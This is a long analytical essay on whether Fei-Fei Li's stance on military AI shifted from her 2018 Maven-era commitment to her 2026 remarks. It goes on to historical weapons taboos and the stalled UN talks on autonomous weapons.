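In September 2017, Li probably didn't think Maven was weaponizing AI. She was excited about winning the contract, and she treated talk of AI weapons as a damaging theme that reporters might take up. If she already held the principle she stated in May 2018, then either she didn't think Maven weaponized AI or she was supporting a project that violated that principle. The first explanation is simpler and matches Google's public position that the software was for non-offensive uses.

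She may have changed her mind by the following May, after thousands of colleagues had protested and professors at her own university had signed a letter addressed to her. But she didn't say so, and as an executive at a company still doing the work, she may not have felt free to. Her carefully worded statement could have come from someone who regretted Maven or from someone who still thought it was fine.

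Alternatively, Li may have used "work on" to mean only her own research. She was chief scientist of the division that held the contract, and she wrote that "we" were close to getting it, but none of the published emails show her designing or supervising Maven's software. A scientist can refuse to build something herself and still be happy for her employer to sell it. Li never claimed to hold that position, though, and it would be an uncomfortable one for a vice president.

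Li's return to Stanford that September, three months after Greene's announcement, doesn't settle the question either. Her Google job had been a sabbatical from the start, so the timing doesn't show that she left in protest. In *Pins and Needles in D.C.*, the first chapter of the memoir Macmillan published in 2023, she recalls testifying before Congress on June 26, 2018, "only months away from a full-time return to the university." She describes the public's anger at Silicon Valley and says her job at Google put her at the center of it, but she doesn't mention Maven in the chapter.

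Li most likely never counted Maven as weaponized AI, although the evidence for this is much better for 2017 than for 2018. If so, her principle ruled out less than many *Times* readers assumed. It would have allowed her to support software that finds trucks for the Air Force, as long as she didn't think the project's purpose was to build a weapon.

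## Did Li's position change between 2018 and 2026?

In the eight years between her statement to the *Times* and her conversation with Isaacson, Li testified before Congress, wrote a memoir and gave many interviews, but she rarely talked about war in them. The little she did say suggests that she never opposed all military AI, and that she had long believed much of what she told Isaacson.

### After Maven

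The most useful source is a November 2018 *Wired* profile, *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity* (Hempel, 2018). It is mainly about the biases that AI's makers build into it and Li's plan to fix that, but it also covers Maven. According to Hempel, before the protest Li considered the technology fairly harmless and didn't expect employees to revolt over it. Li attributed the uproar more to its timing than to the project, because people in Silicon Valley were just beginning to worry about how powerful AI was and what they owed the public.

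This makes it more likely that Li never counted Maven as weaponized AI. She had a motive for saying she didn't, since the leaked emails had embarrassed her and look better if the project was harmless. But she wrote those emails before anyone was protesting, and their excited tone fits what she told Hempel.

Li also worked on the AI principles that Google published in June 2018. Hempel reports that she had been preparing to return to Stanford but stayed to see them finished. *True Superhero Fei-Fei Li’s Fight To Ensure AI Works For All*, from the New York spy museum SPYSCAPE, credits her with rewriting the company's guidelines. This overstates her role, because a group of Google scientists and executives wrote them. The museum also dates the founding of her Stanford institute two years too early.

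The principles ruled out weapons but let Google continue other military work. Someone who thought all military work was wrong would probably not have delayed her return to Stanford for them. Still, a company's rules are a compromise, so they are only a rough guide to what any one contributor believed.

On June 26, 2018, less than four weeks after Greene told her staff that Google would drop Maven, Li testified at a House hearing titled "Artificial Intelligence—With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility." Hempel recounts that Timothy Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also testified. Li wanted to talk about how AI would change people's work and daily lives, and she thought warnings about AI as a threat to human existence were getting too much attention. Hempel doesn't mention Maven when describing the hearing, and Li,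 who was still a Google executive, had good reason not to raise it.

In April 2019, back at Stanford, Li spoke on stage for 90 minutes with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He described two futures that frightened him. In one, machines know people well enough to steer whom they date and vote for. In the other, a totalitarian government uses AI to watch and control everyone around the clock. Li acknowledged the dangers but pointed out that many past advances, including fire, could have led to similar catastrophes in the hands of would-be totalitarians, according to Stanford HAI's *The Historian and The Technologist* (2019).

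Li compared AI to fire in both 2019 and 2026, but she drew different lessons from the comparison. In 2019 she used it to reassure people, since humanity has lived with dangerous tools before. In 2026, speaking with Isaacson, she used it to argue that AI will be used in war because every other tool has been. Both arguments depend on AI being a tool like the others, which Harari doubted. He was worried about "an algorithm that understands me better than I understand myself."

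The danger Li and Harari discussed was a government using AI against its own citizens. Stanford HAI's account of the evening doesn't mention weapons or armies.

### The memoir and later interviews

Li's memoir, *The Worlds I See*, came out in November 2023, and reviewers commented on the Pentagon episode. The Conversation's *Fascination, persistence and optimism* treats it as the one controversy in the career of "something of a role model." An unsigned online review calls the book's Google chapters "a bit guarded." The reviewer says Li is torn in those chapters between her colleagues' good intentions and her fear that the same tools could serve "digital authoritarianism," and thinks a book that argues for human-centered AI should have gone further.

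That reviewer also says the contract was for facial recognition. Maven's software looked for objects such as vehicles in drone video, so the review isn't reliable on details. If the review is right about Li's fear, she had the same worry as on stage with Harari, that a government would watch its own people. That is a different danger from an air force bombing the wrong truck, and the employees who protested in 2018 were talking about war.

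Interviewers who talked to her about the book mostly asked about topics other than Maven. Levy's *Fei-Fei Li Started an AI Revolution by Seeing Like an Algorithm* (2023) mentions her job at Google but not Maven, and covers biased image software, predictions of human extinction, and her request to President Biden for public money for AI research. In MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* (2023), she said that "technology's social impact is messy" and that young engineers should recognize this, because what they create does both good and harm. In 2026 she used the same adjective with Isaacson, calling war, control and the economy "the messy reality."

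Li's "double-edged sword" comparison also predates the Isaacson interview. In November 2025 she told the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky that technology is a net benefit to humanity but that every technology is a double-edged sword. "We can screw this up as well," she said (quoted in Lenny Distilled, *The Godmother of AI on jobs, robots*, 2025).

A month later, she mentioned her childhood love of fighter jets in passing to Ferriss, but neither of them discussed the jets' use in war. Ferriss had said early on, while asking why her parents left China, that "we're not going to get into any geopolitics." Li called herself a "pragmatic optimist" and added that this was "the boring kind." She said people build civilizations because they hope to make life better, though they also do "a lot of bad things" in the process. She had made a similar point to Isaacson when she said history was war, science and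 art all at once.

In 2026 Li talked to *Scientific American* about the need to fund basic science, to Bloomberg about robots and extinction, and to the podcaster Andrew Huberman about whether AI can replace people (文婷 (2026), in *李飞飞最新访谈*, has the highlights). She also discussed curiosity and civic responsibility with Kotkin, according to the Hoover Institution. In November she and Lisa Su discussed computing power and robots at a robotics conference, as 雷峰网's *李飞飞对话苏姿丰* reports. None of the published summaries of these conversations mentions weapons. The arms race discussed in her interview with the Berggruen Institute, which ifeng translated, was among animals in the Cambrian, when some of them evolved sight.

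Li came closest to discussing the politics of military AI in the Bloomberg interview, where she criticized people in Silicon Valley who she thinks distract from real policy work by talking about extinction or machines ruling humanity. She also said that anyone who claims to know better than everyone else what is best for humanity is dangerous, according to NetEase's *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (2026). That warning applies to both sides of Isaacson's question, because a software company that refuses the Pentagon is overruling an elected government about what keeps the country safe, and one that arms the Pentagon may be helping a few generals and engineers decide how everyone else will live with autonomous weapons.

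Li's silence is weak evidence about her opinions, because interviewers choose the questions, but it is some evidence about her priorities. People who campaign against autonomous weapons raise the subject unprompted, and so do people who think Silicon Valley has a duty to arm the country. Li raises education, bias, public funding and jobs. In eight years of interviews on AI's effects on society, she doesn't seem to have made war one of her subjects, either to support or to oppose military uses of AI.

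### Whose values a tool carries

One of Li's favorite ideas does bear on weapons. In December 2017, three months after she called Maven "a great win," she told the political scientist Ian Bremmer that there is "no independent goal or value of machines" (GZERO Media, 2017). She was talking about raising children in an age of AI. In August 2026, *TechRadar* made her more polished version its quote of the day: "Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values." Afifi-Sabet (2026) takes it to mean that AI reflects the values of the people who build and deploy it.

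If the builders count too, this is close to the opposite of the old claim that a tool is neutral and only its user can be good or bad. Suppose a company writes software that marks trucks in drone video. Its engineers have to decide how high a confidence score the program needs before it draws a box around something. If the threshold is 60 percent, the program will find most of the trucks but also box many tractors. If it is 95 percent, the boxes will nearly always be right, but the program will miss some rocket launchers. The engineers also decide whether the officer sees the score or just the box. In making these choices, they judge which mistakes are worse before any soldier opens the program.

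The army then decides whether to use the boxes to count traffic or to plan strikes, and how long an analyst gets to check each one.

Li applies the idea to uses she dislikes. Huxiu reports that she told Kotkin the same simulation technology can help train robots and develop medicines, but can also produce deepfakes. In the Berggruen interview, she said AI is a means and the end is a good society in which everybody can thrive.

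This view fits her 2018 commitment well. If a tool carries its makers' values, an engineer who writes a targeting program for an army shares responsibility for how the army uses it, and so has a reason to refuse to write it.

It is harder to reconcile with the list of stones, knives and gunpowder that she gave Isaacson, in which tools enter war no matter who made them. But both can be true, because AI may be certain to reach armies and still reflect the choices of whoever built the version they use. An engineer who accepts both could plausibly join in, so that careful people set the threshold on those boxes, or stay out, because joining in would make her partly responsible for the strikes. Li hasn't publicly drawn either conclusion.

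### Her statements by kind

The table sorts what Li said or did about military AI into predictions, personal commitments and judgments about others. It leaves out her general remarks about tools and fire.

| Date | Prediction | Personal commitment | Judgment about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 (emails) | None | None | Winning Maven would be "a great win" for Google |
| May 2018 (*New York Times*) | None | Won't work on a project she thinks is "to weaponize AI" | None, beyond a belief that AI should benefit people |
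| June 2018 (Google's principles) | None | None | Helps write rules that bar weapons but allow other military work |
| 2026 (Isaacson) | War will use AI | None | AI is sometimes needed "to defend peace" and sometimes needs control; no single answer on whether tech companies should serve the military |

Li made one prediction and one personal commitment, eight years apart. Judgments about others are the only kind of statement she made more than once, and they were roughly consistent: each time, she leaned toward accepting some military AI.

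### Did she reverse herself?

The table shows no reversal in Li's position, because no column contains two entries that contradict each other. Gioino describes a "shift" by comparing a commitment from 2018 with a prediction from 2026.

The best evidence for a reversal is her remark that it is "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that our tools will stay out of the military. If she was criticizing engineers who refuse military work, the criticism may also apply to her own position in 2018. But in 2018 she said only that she wouldn't help weaponize AI. She didn't say that AI would stay out of war, and she could hardly have believed it while her employer was working for the Pentagon.

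Li's silence in 2026 about her own commitment is slightly stronger evidence of a change. Isaacson asked about tech people who withdraw from national security work, which gave her a natural opening to say that she still refused to build weapons herself. She may not have said so because she no longer refuses. But he asked her which of two things was more dangerous, not what she would work on, and she was trying to avoid taking sides. People dodging a question about refusal don't usually volunteer their own, so the omission makes it only slightly more likely that she has dropped her commitment.

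The opposite view is that Li's position didn't change, because a person can expect armies to use AI and still refuse to build weapons. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto laboratory that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, moved to Canada in the 1980s partly because he didn't want Pentagon money for his research. He has also warned for years that robot soldiers are coming, which doesn't contradict his refusal. This argument would settle the question if Li had told Isaacson only that war will use AI, but she said more than that.

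But she also said that we sometimes need AI "to defend peace," which is a reason to build military AI rather than a forecast. As far as her published interviews show, she hadn't given such a reason in public before. In 2018 the public heard from her what she wouldn't do, and in 2026 it heard what AI is needed for, with nothing about refusing. That is a real change in emphasis, which a reader who knew only these two statements could fairly notice.

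The change in Li's emphasis may not reflect a change in her beliefs. In 2017 she was delighted that Google was about to win a contract for Maven, a program set up for a war against the Islamic State. She then helped write rules that let Google keep working for the military as long as it built no weapons. Both suggest that she already found some military AI acceptable. If so, what she told Isaacson was new mainly in that she said it openly.

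The emails show that Li wanted the contract, but they don't show why. She may have thought that better video analysis would protect soldiers and civilians, or she may just have liked seeing her division beat its competitors. Only the first motive would be an early form of "defend peace." Her support for Maven is therefore good evidence that she had no blanket objection to military work in 2017, but much weaker evidence that she already believed in it.

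Li's principles did not change in 2018, although her emails also support a less flattering reading. In this version, she enthusiastically supported Maven in September, adopted a principle against it in May when thousands of colleagues were angry, and drifted back to her original view once the anger had passed. The *Times* statement would then be the exception. That holds only if she meant her principle to cover Maven, and she told Hempel that autumn that she had thought the technology harmless. She had let readers assume more than she meant, which isn't very admirable.

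Li's emphasis shifted between 2018 and 2026, but it would be misleading to say that her principles did. Her 2018 commitment was narrow, and her published remarks from 2026 don't contradict it. An interviewer could find out whether she still holds to it by asking if she would work on a weapon today.

### The AMD deal and AMD's military customers

Gioino noted that Li made her remarks just as she was taking a senior job at AMD, so readers may suspect that the job explains them. AMD designs processors for computers and data centers and is Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. On September 28, 2026, it announced that it would buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026) presented the purchase as part of that rivalry. The two companies had already begun a "deep technical partnership" in 2025, according to *With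 AMD’s $8.2 billion World Labs deal, Lisa Su and Fei-Fei Li* (Hinchliffe, 2026).

AMD announced on November 16 that it had closed the deal. Kwon (2026), in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*, reported that, according to AMD's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the deal closed on November 13 and AMD issued 14,978,322 shares to the owners of World Labs. Those shares were less than 1 percent of AMD, whose market value had recently passed $1 trillion, but they were still worth a great deal of money for a startup with about 50 employees. Li, as a co-founder, presumably received a good part of it.

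AMD sells to the government, including its nuclear weapons program. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, runs a supercomputer called El Capitan on tens of thousands of AMD chips. El Capitan was the fastest in the world when it entered the official ranking in November 2024. The United States hasn't set off a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so the laboratory uses simulations to work out how aging warheads would behave. AMD chips also power Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, but scientists use it for open research on subjects such as climate and materials.

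AMD acquired most of its chips for weapons and other military equipment when it bought Xilinx in 2022. Xilinx invented the field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the customer can rearrange after buying it. Armed forces like these chips because they buy radars in small numbers, keep them for decades and need to update them when an enemy changes its signals. On its website, AMD offers versions for radar, electronic warfare (jamming enemy signals and resisting jamming), military radio and satellites, some built to survive extreme temperatures or radiation.

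This business seems to be a small part of the company. AMD's annual report for 2024 puts these chips in its Embedded segment, which had sales of $3.6 billion out of a total of $25.8 billion. The segment also sells to carmakers, factories, hospitals and telephone companies, and AMD doesn't give a separate figure for defense. Defense sales in that segment were therefore less than 14 percent of AMD's total sales, and probably much less. That excludes chips for government supercomputers, which AMD counts under data centers.

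Little of this is plainly weaponized AI in Li's sense. El Capitan mostly simulates physics. A radar chip may run a neural network to distinguish missiles from birds, but that counts as weaponized AI only if one considers the radar part of the weapon it guides. Her 2018 commitment also covered only the projects she works on, not everything her employer sells.

### Does the new job explain her remarks?

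A job at AMD might affect what an executive says about AI in war. If she told a popular podcast that engineers should refuse to work for the military, she would have to explain herself to colleagues who sell radar chips, and perhaps to customers in Washington. Calling the subject nuanced would offend neither group. This can affect honest people too, because most of us find it easier to believe things that make our jobs comfortable.

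Self-interest could explain almost anything Li might have said. If she had told Isaacson that AI must never be used in weapons, a cynic could have replied that AMD's new chief scientist was trying to improve the company's image. Her 2018 position can be explained the same way. Google was then losing employees over Maven, so an executive who said that weaponizing AI was against her principles was helping her employer as well as herself. If self-interest discredits what she said in 2026, it discredits the earlier statement at least as much, so it can't show that she abandoned a sincere position.

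Li said mostly similar things before she had any reason to please AMD. She compared AI to fire in April 2019, the spring after she left Google, when she was a professor at Stanford. She called technology's effects messy in 2023, before World Labs existed. So the job can't have given her the idea that AI is one more powerful tool that people will use for good and ill. Her prediction about war follows easily from that idea. The job could at most explain her remark about defending peace, which has no precedent in her earlier statements. Isaacson's question explains that remark just as well, because he had brought up Ukraine, where most of his listeners would agree that one side is defending itself.

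Knowing the recording date would mainly help rule out explanations for Li's remarks. The podcast's launch announcement suggests she probably spoke to Isaacson before mid-October. If they recorded before she began negotiating with AMD, the job can't explain anything she said. If they recorded during the talks, or between the announcement and the closing, she already had a large financial stake in AMD's goodwill, though she didn't yet work there. If they recorded in late November, she was a company officer speaking in public, perhaps with advice from its communications staff.

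None of these dates would prove that AMD influenced her. Even the last would show only that she had an incentive, which she might have ignored. Stronger evidence would be something like an earlier interview in which she rejected military AI outright, or a message from AMD asking her to be careful. Neither is publicly known.

Her work at AMD will be better evidence of her commitment than the timing is. The World Labs team will continue its research on foundation models, large general-purpose models that others build products on, and help AMD's engineers design future AI infrastructure, according to Yicai's *AMD完成对World Labs的收购* (2026). That plan includes no defense project. But robots can train in World Labs' simulated worlds, and when Ferriss compared this to a flight simulator for robots, Li said that was part of the goal. A drone could learn to fly through a ruined apartment block in such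 a world, and that skill could be used to find survivors or to attack people.

If a drone maker bought the software off the shelf, Li could say, without contradicting her words from 2018, that her team had made it for another purpose. That would be much harder to say if her team built the apartment block to order for a company that makes attack drones.

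## Has war always used the newest tools? The historical cases

Li bases her prediction about AI on the claim that people have always taken their tools to war. That is close to true of tools in general but less true of particular weapons. Germany lost the Second World War without firing its nerve gas, and the United States lost in Vietnam without using a nuclear bomb.

### Gunpowder, aircraft, radio and computers

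Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder in the ninth century, apparently while looking for an elixir of life. A Chinese military manual of 1044 gives recipes for it, and European armies had cannon by the 1320s. Later inventions reached the battlefield much faster. Guglielmo Marconi sent his first radio signals in the mid-1890s, and in May 1905 a Japanese ship used radio to report the position of the Russian fleet before the battle of Tsushima. Early electronic computers were built for war. British codebreakers were using a machine called Colossus to help break German messages by early 1944, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, finished in 1945, to calculate artillery tables.

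Governments foresaw the danger of aircraft in war and tried to prevent it. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar new inventions for five years. This was easy to promise when nobody could aim accurately from a balloon. France, Germany and Russia didn't sign the renewal in 1907. Four years later, an Italian pilot dropped small bombs by hand from his airplane over Libya.

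Japan made large numbers of guns in the sixteenth century and far fewer under the Tokugawa shoguns. People who doubt that armies always adopt the better weapon often cite this decline, but it's weaker evidence than it looks, because Japanese lords kept plenty of guns in their armories and had no wars to use them in for most of the next two centuries.

Armies differ a great deal in how fast they adopt an invention. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explained this by how much money the invention requires and how much an armed force has to reorganize itself, retrain its people and demote the officers who were good at the old way of fighting. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and reorganization, so few navies built a real carrier force, and Britain, which had the first carrier in 1918, fell behind the United States and Japan. Suicide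 bombing costs very little, but older militant groups with settled habits, such as the Basque group ETA, never adopted it.

In a 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine rather than to any weapon. Civilian companies pay for most of its development, which makes it cheap for armies to acquire, though they may still be slow to reorganize around it. This supports Li's prediction that war will use AI, but one army could do so decades before another.

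### Poison gas

Fritz Haber supervised the first large gas attack of the First World War. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. The Hague conference had banned gas shells in 1899, but Germany argued that the ban did not cover gas released from cylinders. The Allies soon used gas too, and it killed roughly 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war.

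In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas but not its manufacture. Many reserved the right to use it if an enemy did so first. Italy broke the ban in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan broke it in China. Both were attacking people who couldn't retaliate, which is what one would expect if fear of retaliation was the main thing stopping countries from using gas.

The armies of the Second World War had large stocks of gas but hardly used it on the battlefields of Europe, although Nazi Germany murdered prisoners with gas on an enormous scale in its death camps. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald describe a near-consensus among historians on three causes: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armies weren't ready to use it.

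The two political scientists think the role of retaliation is overstated. Their best example is the Pacific, where American troops faced Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. They argue that gas would have been extremely effective there and that Japan could not have retaliated with its own. The United States still didn't use it. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use gas first.

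Skeptics reply that gas is a poor weapon. It blows back when the wind turns, it is hard to transport, and masks protect against much of it. Price and Tannenwald answer that military staffs often judged gas useful and never agreed on the question. They add that armies were unprepared to use gas partly because the stigma had kept it from becoming a normal weapon. This is plausible but hard to test, because generals who thought gas was useless would also have failed to prepare for it. Germany offers a good example of deterrence. It had tabun, a nerve agent the Allies lacked, but seems to have held back partly because Hitler's advisers wrongly believed the Allies had it too.

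Their list of later wars without chemical weapons is also a little too broad, because it includes Vietnam, where American soldiers pumped tear gas into tunnels. According to the Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons*, somebody has used chemical weapons in almost every decade since their invention. Iraq used them against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s. The first large-scale attack in 25 years came in August 2013, during Syria's war.

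Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the Syrian attack strengthened the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and governments around the world were outraged. Evidence against this view would be a government that gassed its enemies, admitted it and defended gas as a normal weapon. Iraq came closest in 1988, when its foreign minister admitted the attacks but said Iran had started it. According to *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* in E-International Relations, other governments failed to carry out the military strikes they had threatened over the 2013 attack, and the UN Security Council couldn't agree on how to assign blame. So the taboo survived mostly as an opinion about gas, with little punishment for violating it, and Syrians continued to be gassed.

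In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price compared gas with bombing from the air. Over the twentieth century people got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs, but never to pictures of civilians choking. Gas seemed stranger with each decade it went unused. If Price is right, the early years of a technology matter a lot, because people can form a habit of using it or of avoiding it.

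### Biological weapons

Japan spread plague in Chinese towns during the Second World War. Since 1945 nobody has shown that an army used germs on a large scale. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and stockpiling such weapons.

Biological weapons were relatively easy to give up. Germs take days to work, spread unpredictably and can infect the army that released them. A country with nuclear weapons also has little need for biological ones as a deterrent.

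The treaty has no inspectors, however. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the truth came out only in the 1990s. Much of the equipment used to grow anthrax can also make vaccines, so a biological weapons program can pass for a medical one. An autonomous weapons program could be even harder to spot, since it might consist of a few dozen programmers in an office.

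### Nuclear weapons

Many people in the 1950s held the same belief about nuclear weapons that Li holds about AI. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) collects their predictions. Lieutenant General James Gavin, a leading promoter of small nuclear weapons for the battlefield, wrote in 1958 that nuclear weapons "will become conventional" because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles accepted the "ultimate inevitability" of this. Admiral Arthur Radford, the top US military officer, expected the whole world to accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get them.

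These men were wrong, because nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. But they knew the weapons well, and precedent supported their view: armies had come to accept nearly every other weapon.

Tannenwald attributes much of this to a taboo, a shared belief that using the bomb first is wrong. A worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries without the bomb built up the taboo, while the US government resisted for years. American officials didn't want to lose a weapon on which their defense plans depended, and they held the traditional military view that a technology is morally neutral and everything depends on how it is used. Their opponents wanted to rule out the weapon itself, however small the bomb or remote the target, and their view gradually won. The restraint has worked even though the nuclear powers have signed no treaty forbidding all use of the bomb.

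The obvious objection is that leaders feared being bombed in return. An article on the defense website War on the Rocks argues that even in the Cuban Missile Crisis they saw no clear advantage in striking first, because a nuclear attack would lead to retaliation in kind. That explanation seems sufficient for the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962.

Fear of retaliation explains other cases less well. In the first decade after 1945, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than anyone else and little reason to fear retaliation, yet it didn't use them in Korea or to rescue the French at Dien Bien Phu. It also ruled them out against Iraq in 1991. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, adds that fear of retaliation can't explain why Britain fought Argentina over the Falklands without using nuclear weapons.

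But Britain won that war without them, and none of these conflicts threatened the survival of the nuclear power involved. Price and Tannenwald acknowledge this, but reply that American leaders in the 1950s seriously considered using the bomb for modest stakes, whereas today most people can imagine using it only in the direst emergency, if at all. The number of Soviet missiles does not fully explain that change. They also grant that shortages of bombs, doubts about whether they would work, worried allies and luck all helped keep the bomb from being used.

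The taboo may also be weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account suggests. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. A majority approved of killing 100,000 Iranian civilians with a nuclear bomb to avoid losing 20,000 American soldiers. Answering a survey is easier than ordering a nuclear strike, but a leader who wanted to break the taboo might find more support than expected.

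This is consistent with Li's remark to Isaacson, which was only that tools find their way into military practice. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and plan around them every day. The stronger prediction, that armies would come to fire them like any other shell, was wrong.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

By the early 1990s, a soldier could in principle carry a laser that would permanently blind people at a distance. A Chinese state company was offering one for sale in 1995, and the US Army had been developing its own. That October, governments banned lasers designed to blind by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that also restricts incendiary weapons. The Pentagon canceled its weapon at about the same time.

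The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that acts as guardian of the laws of war, cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as proof that prevention works. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that the ban came before the weapons were widespread. It has held well. Armies gave up little by accepting it, because an army that can shoot a soldier has little need to blind him. The ban was also narrow, covering only one use of lasers. Armies still use them to measure distances, guide bombs and burn drones.

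Antipersonnel mines were much harder to ban, since armies had already laid tens of millions of them. They are cheap and guard a border day and night. They also share a defect with some autonomous weapons, in that the person who deploys one doesn't know who will trigger it. In 1997 a coalition of campaigners and mostly small and middle-sized countries produced the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell below 4,000 a year in 2013 and 2014.

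But Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left the treaty, citing the security situation in their region, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although its terms don't allow this, and has been using mines against the Russian army, which uses them widely. Myanmar, North Korea and Iran have also laid new mines, as have armed groups in a dozen countries.

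Casualties reached 6,929 in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of this to new use, production and purchases. But the total is a poor measure of whether the treaty works, because many victims step on mines from earlier wars. Syria had 1,602 casualties, mostly because people were going home after the Assad government fell. Myanmar, which had 1,891, never signed the treaty. Deminers also destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

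The treaty still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during the past reporting year. But the five countries that left all lie on or near Russia's border. They wanted mines back once they no longer felt safe, and it is unclear how many of the remaining members would do the same with a hostile army next door.

### On which side does AI fall?

How horrifying weapons are doesn't explain why some stayed in storage and others were used. Price and Tannenwald note that the firestorms American bombers started in Tokyo in March 1945 caused more destruction than the Hiroshima bomb. Yet bombing cities from the air never became taboo in the same way. The answers to three practical questions explain more, though they involve some guesswork.

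| Weapon | Is it obvious when someone crosses the line? | Can armies manage without it? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Usually | Mostly | Yes, inspectors since 1997 |
| Biological weapons | Not always, since an outbreak can be natural | Yes | Barely |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | In battle so far; their owners say not for deterrence | Explosions easily, arsenals partly |
| Blinding lasers | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
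| Antipersonnel mines | Yes | Many can; countries near Russia say they can't | Yes, on the ground |
| Bombs dropped from aircraft | No, since legality depends on the target | No | Yes, afterwards |
| Autonomous weapons | Rarely | Less and less | Barely |

The second column of answers matters most, because governments have kept their promises about weapons they could do without, and the mine treaty lost members when some decided they needed mines. A clear rule helps because an enemy, a journalist or a voter can see when someone has broken it. Inspection also helps, but the nuclear taboo developed with very little of it.

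AI does badly on all three. It is general-purpose, so an army that gave it up would also lose its translation software and maintenance forecasts, and armies are unlikely to accept that. It is easy to copy, because a trained network is a file that fits on a memory stick, whereas enriching uranium takes a factory the size of several football fields. It is also hard to inspect. The same drone can wait for a pilot's command or attack on its own, depending on a software setting, and an investigator may be unable to tell from the wreckage which it did.

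So AI as a whole belongs with gunpowder and the combustion engine, and Li is right about it. Particular uses of AI could still be banned, as blinding lasers were. At a meeting in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify the other's promise, but neither gains much from breaking it, because no president wants a computer to start a nuclear war. A ban on machines that hunt people would be more demanding, because the armies best at building them would have the most to give up.

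### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed such a rule in Geneva for more than ten years, under the same convention that produced the laser ban. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC asked them to conclude negotiations on a binding treaty by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Support seemed broad that autumn, when 164 states backed an Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly (ICRC, 2024).

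The ICRC proposes that governments ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover those whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly. The restrictions would limit what kinds of target the other weapons may attack, over how large an area, for how long and in what situations. A ship could probably keep a gun that shoots down missiles under these restrictions. The ICRC found the expert group's draft conclusions promising in August 2026, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised them for reflecting areas where governments had begun to agree.

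In early September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that resistance from the United States and Russia was putting an agreement on autonomous weapons in doubt. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers such weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

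Russia's legal argument has some merit, since the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine carries them out. But the same laws already prohibited unnecessary suffering before 1995, and governments still found it useful to specifically ban lasers built to blind people, because general rules leave a lot of room for argument about a particular weapon.

The review conference opened on November 16, 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" it. Even full support from 98 states couldn't settle the matter, because the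 convention's 128 members act by consensus and any one can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back overnight. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the details fit the published outcome. On Friday afternoon the draft referred to negotiating a "framework protocol," a term nobody seemed able to explain. By about two in the morning this had become an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions," whose legal force was undecided. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate," and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

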